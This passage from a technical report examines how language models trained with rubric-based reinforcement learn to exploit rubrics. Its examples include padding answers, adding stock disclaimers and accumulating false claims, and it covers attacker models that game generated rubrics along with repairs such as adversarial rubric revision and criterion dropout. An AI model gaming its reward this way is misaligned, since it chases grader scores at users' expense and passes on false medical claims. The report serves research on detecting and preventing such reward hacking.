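| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The overall rating fell in all four runs, though it fell less when the training judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate of the two. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

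### Presence-based and absence-based criteria

To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria in the rubrics for those 500 prompts. The categories were presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, and absence-based criteria, which reward it for avoiding a fault. The table shows each type's share of the total weight and how often the two models' answers satisfied criteria of that type.

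| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Original model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
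| Avoids a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Satisfaction of presence-based criteria rose by 14.9 points, while satisfaction of absence-based criteria fell by 2.0. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, which a model can often supply with one stock sentence about seeing a doctor.

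With these weights, gains on presence-based criteria raised the average rubric score by about 13.4 points, while losses on absence-based criteria lowered it by about 0.2. Even if the tuned model had failed every absence-based criterion, its score would still have risen by about 9 points.

One row doesn't fit the rest of the evidence. Judges using the rubric found slightly more answers free of false statements after training, but without it they rated the tuned model's answers as less correct. Either the judges check for errors less carefully when they also have to grade a long list of other criteria, or the two sets of instructions measure different things.

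Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24. A likely reason for the smaller drop is that the model's answers to these questions grew to only 1.7 times their original length during training, instead of 2.8 times. The paper says the drop is consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, but those rubrics can't explain it, because the judges gave the ratings without a rubric and the model hadn't trained on HealthBench.

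### Longer answers and false claims

The tuned model's answers also contained more false claims as training went on. Mahmoud and colleagues counted the claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight checkpoints, and compared answers only with others to the same prompt so that hard prompts wouldn't distort the result. Answers that satisfied more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false was practically uncorrelated with the number of these criteria satisfied (−0.01).

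The simplest explanation is that longer answers contain more claims, including more false ones. If 10% of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims has two false ones and an answer with 40 has four. A reader of the longer answer is no more likely to be misled by any one sentence, but has twice as many false claims to act on.

Mahmoud and colleagues say that these correlations don't establish a cause. To test whether the imbalance in the rubric caused the decline, they would have to train again with more weight on absence-based criteria and compare the results.

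### Three true facts and a false one

Suppose a user with a headache asks how much paracetamol an adult can take. The rubric gives 6 points for the right single dose and 6 for the daily maximum. It also gives 2 points each for the drug's other name, the forms it comes in, and the fact that it lowers fever. These last three facts are true, but the user doesn't need them.

One answer gives only the dose and the maximum. A second adds the three facts. A third does the same but also says that paracetamol is safe with any cold remedy, which is false and dangerous because many cold remedies also contain it. The table uses the weighted formula from the first section.

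| Rubric | Short answer | With three facts | With three facts and the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five criteria above | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plus "makes a false claim" (−2) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Plus "makes a false claim" (−12) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| The five criteria, with zero for any false claim | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Dose and maximum only, with zero for any false claim | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

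The 2-point penalty makes up 10% of the rubric's weight, close to the 8.6% in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics. The dangerous answer still beats the short one, which would win only if the penalty exceeded the 6 points that the extra facts earn. Because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, an update that favours the dangerous answer over the short one also makes the false claim more likely.

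A large penalty deals with the false claim, but the rubric still rewards the irrelevant facts. To stop this, the customer has to delete the criteria for those facts, as in the last row. The short answer then ties with the second answer, and a length limit could break the tie.

### Judges without a rubric have biases too

The finding that the tuned model got worse depends on judges whose instructions were not neutral. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to count false claims and to score an answer that lists many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The correctness scale also uses the number of errors rather than the error rate, so an answer with one or two incorrect claims gets a 5 and one with three or four gets a 3. Doubling an answer's length at the same error rate could therefore lower its score by two points.

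All three judges preferred the original model, on 68% to 73% of prompts, but they all had the same instructions. It's reasonable to want short, accurate medical answers. Still, a judge with different instructions might have valued the extra completeness more.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Two judges compared the untrained Qwen3-4B with versions trained on summed criteria. The judges had no rubric, but their instructions mentioned unnecessary verbosity. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and pairs where its verdict changed with the order of the answers.

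| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the judges reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same answers. A judge without a rubric therefore applies its own preferences rather than revealing an answer's true quality, and only people who know the subject can settle a disagreement like this one. Neither study had experts compare the tuned and original models' answers. The experts who compared research plans for Goel and colleagues mostly preferred the tuned model's, but that model had trained with a length limit and for fewer steps.

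### Missing penalties or a faulty sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal in medicine but attributes it to adding up separate verdicts. As the previous section described, changing only how the criteria were combined recovered part of the lost appropriateness.

The two explanations, missing penalties and the summing of scores, are compatible. When the researchers edited untrained answers to recommend an unwarranted high-risk test, the summed reward rose by 0.3 points because no criterion penalised the test. When they deleted the most important recommendation, the reward fell by only 0.9 points, which an answer can easily make up on other criteria because the scores are added together.

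Supervised fine-tuning on a published set of answers, each the best of six by rubric score, avoided the loss and raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3. Picking the best of six ordinary answers gives a model much less chance to exploit a rubric's gaps than hundreds of steps of reinforcement do. A customer with an incomplete rubric could consider this method instead of RFT, though it lowered an 8B model's GPQA-Diamond score by 12 points.

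### How generated rubrics fail

Many customers will have a language model write their rubrics. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models write rubrics for questions that the supplied documents can't answer, where the only honest response is to say that they can't.

In one example, the answer was required to be a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and give no such probability. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet awarded up to 20 of its 100 points for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trial existed, and up to 15 for not hedging. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer explaining why no figure was possible scored 36.

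For each question, Qin and colleagues gave the generated rubric to an attacking model, which wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible. They counted the rubric as exploited if that answer scored at least as high as a prepared honest answer and also broke a list of rules about which claims the documents support. On 150 questions, the share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini.

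They then asked three of the models to make sure their rubrics rewarded faithful use of the evidence. On 45 especially difficult questions, the exploited share fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was larger than chance would easily explain. Rubrics that followed the list of rules were never exploited on those 45 questions, which is unsurprising because the same list determined what counted as a violation.

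The exact rates are uncertain. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, the exploited share was 33%, 67% or 76% depending on which model checked for violations. Results also varied between rubrics that the same model wrote for the same question. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 questions, 27 questions had some rubrics that failed and some that didn't. A customer should therefore test the rubric they plan to use, even if a good model wrote it.

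### Negative criteria

The obvious fix is to add criteria for faults, like the ones against self-praise described earlier. There is little evidence on how well this works in general. The reweighted sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* included penalties for needless tests and didn't improve appropriateness, but the penalties applied to only 2.6% of the criteria, so this was a weak test.

The paper's failure clauses, which void a whole group of criteria, worked somewhat better. With the groups and clauses in place, adding a needless test to an answer lowered its reward by 5.8 points. However, the clauses made only a small difference to appropriateness after training.

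A fault criterion works only if the judge can detect the fault. A general rule such as "contains no false statements" relies on the judge's own knowledge, and judges that look for errors often report errors that aren't there, as in the test by Kumar and colleagues. If any reported error meant a score of zero, many good answers would fail. A specific criterion, such as "says paracetamol is safe with any cold remedy", is much easier to apply but covers only one mistake.

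### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training starts. One model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but is bad in some specific way. The judge scores it, and if it gets full marks, a separate model checks whether the fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are intact. It repeats this for up to seven rounds.

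The repaired rubrics ranked the better of two answers first 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. They were only slightly longer, with the average rubric on one benchmark growing from 4.36 criteria to 4.66. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers.

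Yang and colleagues also trained three small Qwen models with each type of rubric. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Model | Untrained | Rubric written in one attempt | Repaired rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.4 |

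The gains are encouraging, but Yang and colleagues didn't track hacking during training and describe this evidence as indirect. The test for accepting a revision is also weak. With five equally weighted criteria, a bad answer that fails only the new criterion still scores 0.80, and an honest but incomplete answer could easily score less.

### Updating the rubric during training

An attacking model can't predict every fault that training will produce. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria as the faults appear. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight answers from the current model with eight from a control model, either the original model or the one from the previous step. It then turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria, about eight per prompt. One new criterion was that the answer should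 avoid listing too much.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. These are its win rates after training on general questions:

| Rubric during training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Written by people, fixed | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| The same, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
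| Updated by comparison with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Updated by comparison with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The fixed rubric raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points, but the whole gain disappeared after the adjustment for length. Updating the rubric improved the length-adjusted win rate, but by much less than 16.4 points. Adding the same general requirements to every rubric improved it almost as much and is far simpler. Rezaei and colleagues didn't count false claims, so it's unclear whether either method reduced them.

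The updates can also introduce errors. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards only saying that limewater turns milky. The researchers want an updated rubric to also reward saying that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulphur dioxide turns limewater milky too, so the new criterion would reward a false claim.

### Dropping criteria at random

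The remedy in *Rubric Dropout* is to ignore a random part of the rubric at each training step, without changing the rubric's wording. The judge scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

Ignoring about half the criteria raised the average score Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the 8B model late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The best scores during training hardly changed in medicine and rose by about 2 points in science, so the main benefit was a slower decline. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 when all the criteria were used. Ignoring 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than using them all. Ignoring similar criteria together worked better than ignoring them independently, because otherwise a near-duplicate of an ignored criterion could still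 reward the same trick.

Dropout can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, such as false promises, because it only selects at random from the existing criteria. Claude graded the answers with the benchmarks' own rubrics, and presence-based criteria carry about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics. The results therefore show that dropout makes existing criteria harder to exploit, but they don't show that it makes answers more concise or reduces errors the rubrics don't list.

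### Repairs a hosted customer can use

Any repair finished before the job starts, such as attacking and revising the rubric, will work on every service. A customer with one shared rubric has to do this only once. If each prompt has its own rubric, the customer can store the revised criteria in the training file, along with the specific false claims to penalise. A multigrader or Lambda function can then set the reward to zero when the judge finds one of those claims.

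Updating the rubric during a job is harder because the `score_model` prompt stays the same throughout. A Lambda function could call a model to write new criteria, but it would also need answers from a control model and would have to apply the same new criteria to every answer in a group. Updating the rubric between jobs is more practical. The customer can have a model compare the tuned and original models' answers and suggest new criteria, then check those criteria by hand and train again with the revised rubric.

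The original version of dropout needs custom training code, because it uses the step number to choose which criteria to ignore. A customer could approximate it by listing each prompt several times in the training file, each time with a different random half of its criteria. The template would insert the criteria from each line, so all answers in a group would be graded on the same ones. No one seems to have tested this approximation.

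To find out whether a rubric has this problem, a customer can first add up how much of its weight penalises faults. After training, two judge models from different companies can compare 200 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the tuned model and one from the original, without seeing the rubric. Showing every pair to both judges in both orders takes 800 calls. Experts should then read the pairs on which the judges disagree with each other or with the rubric.
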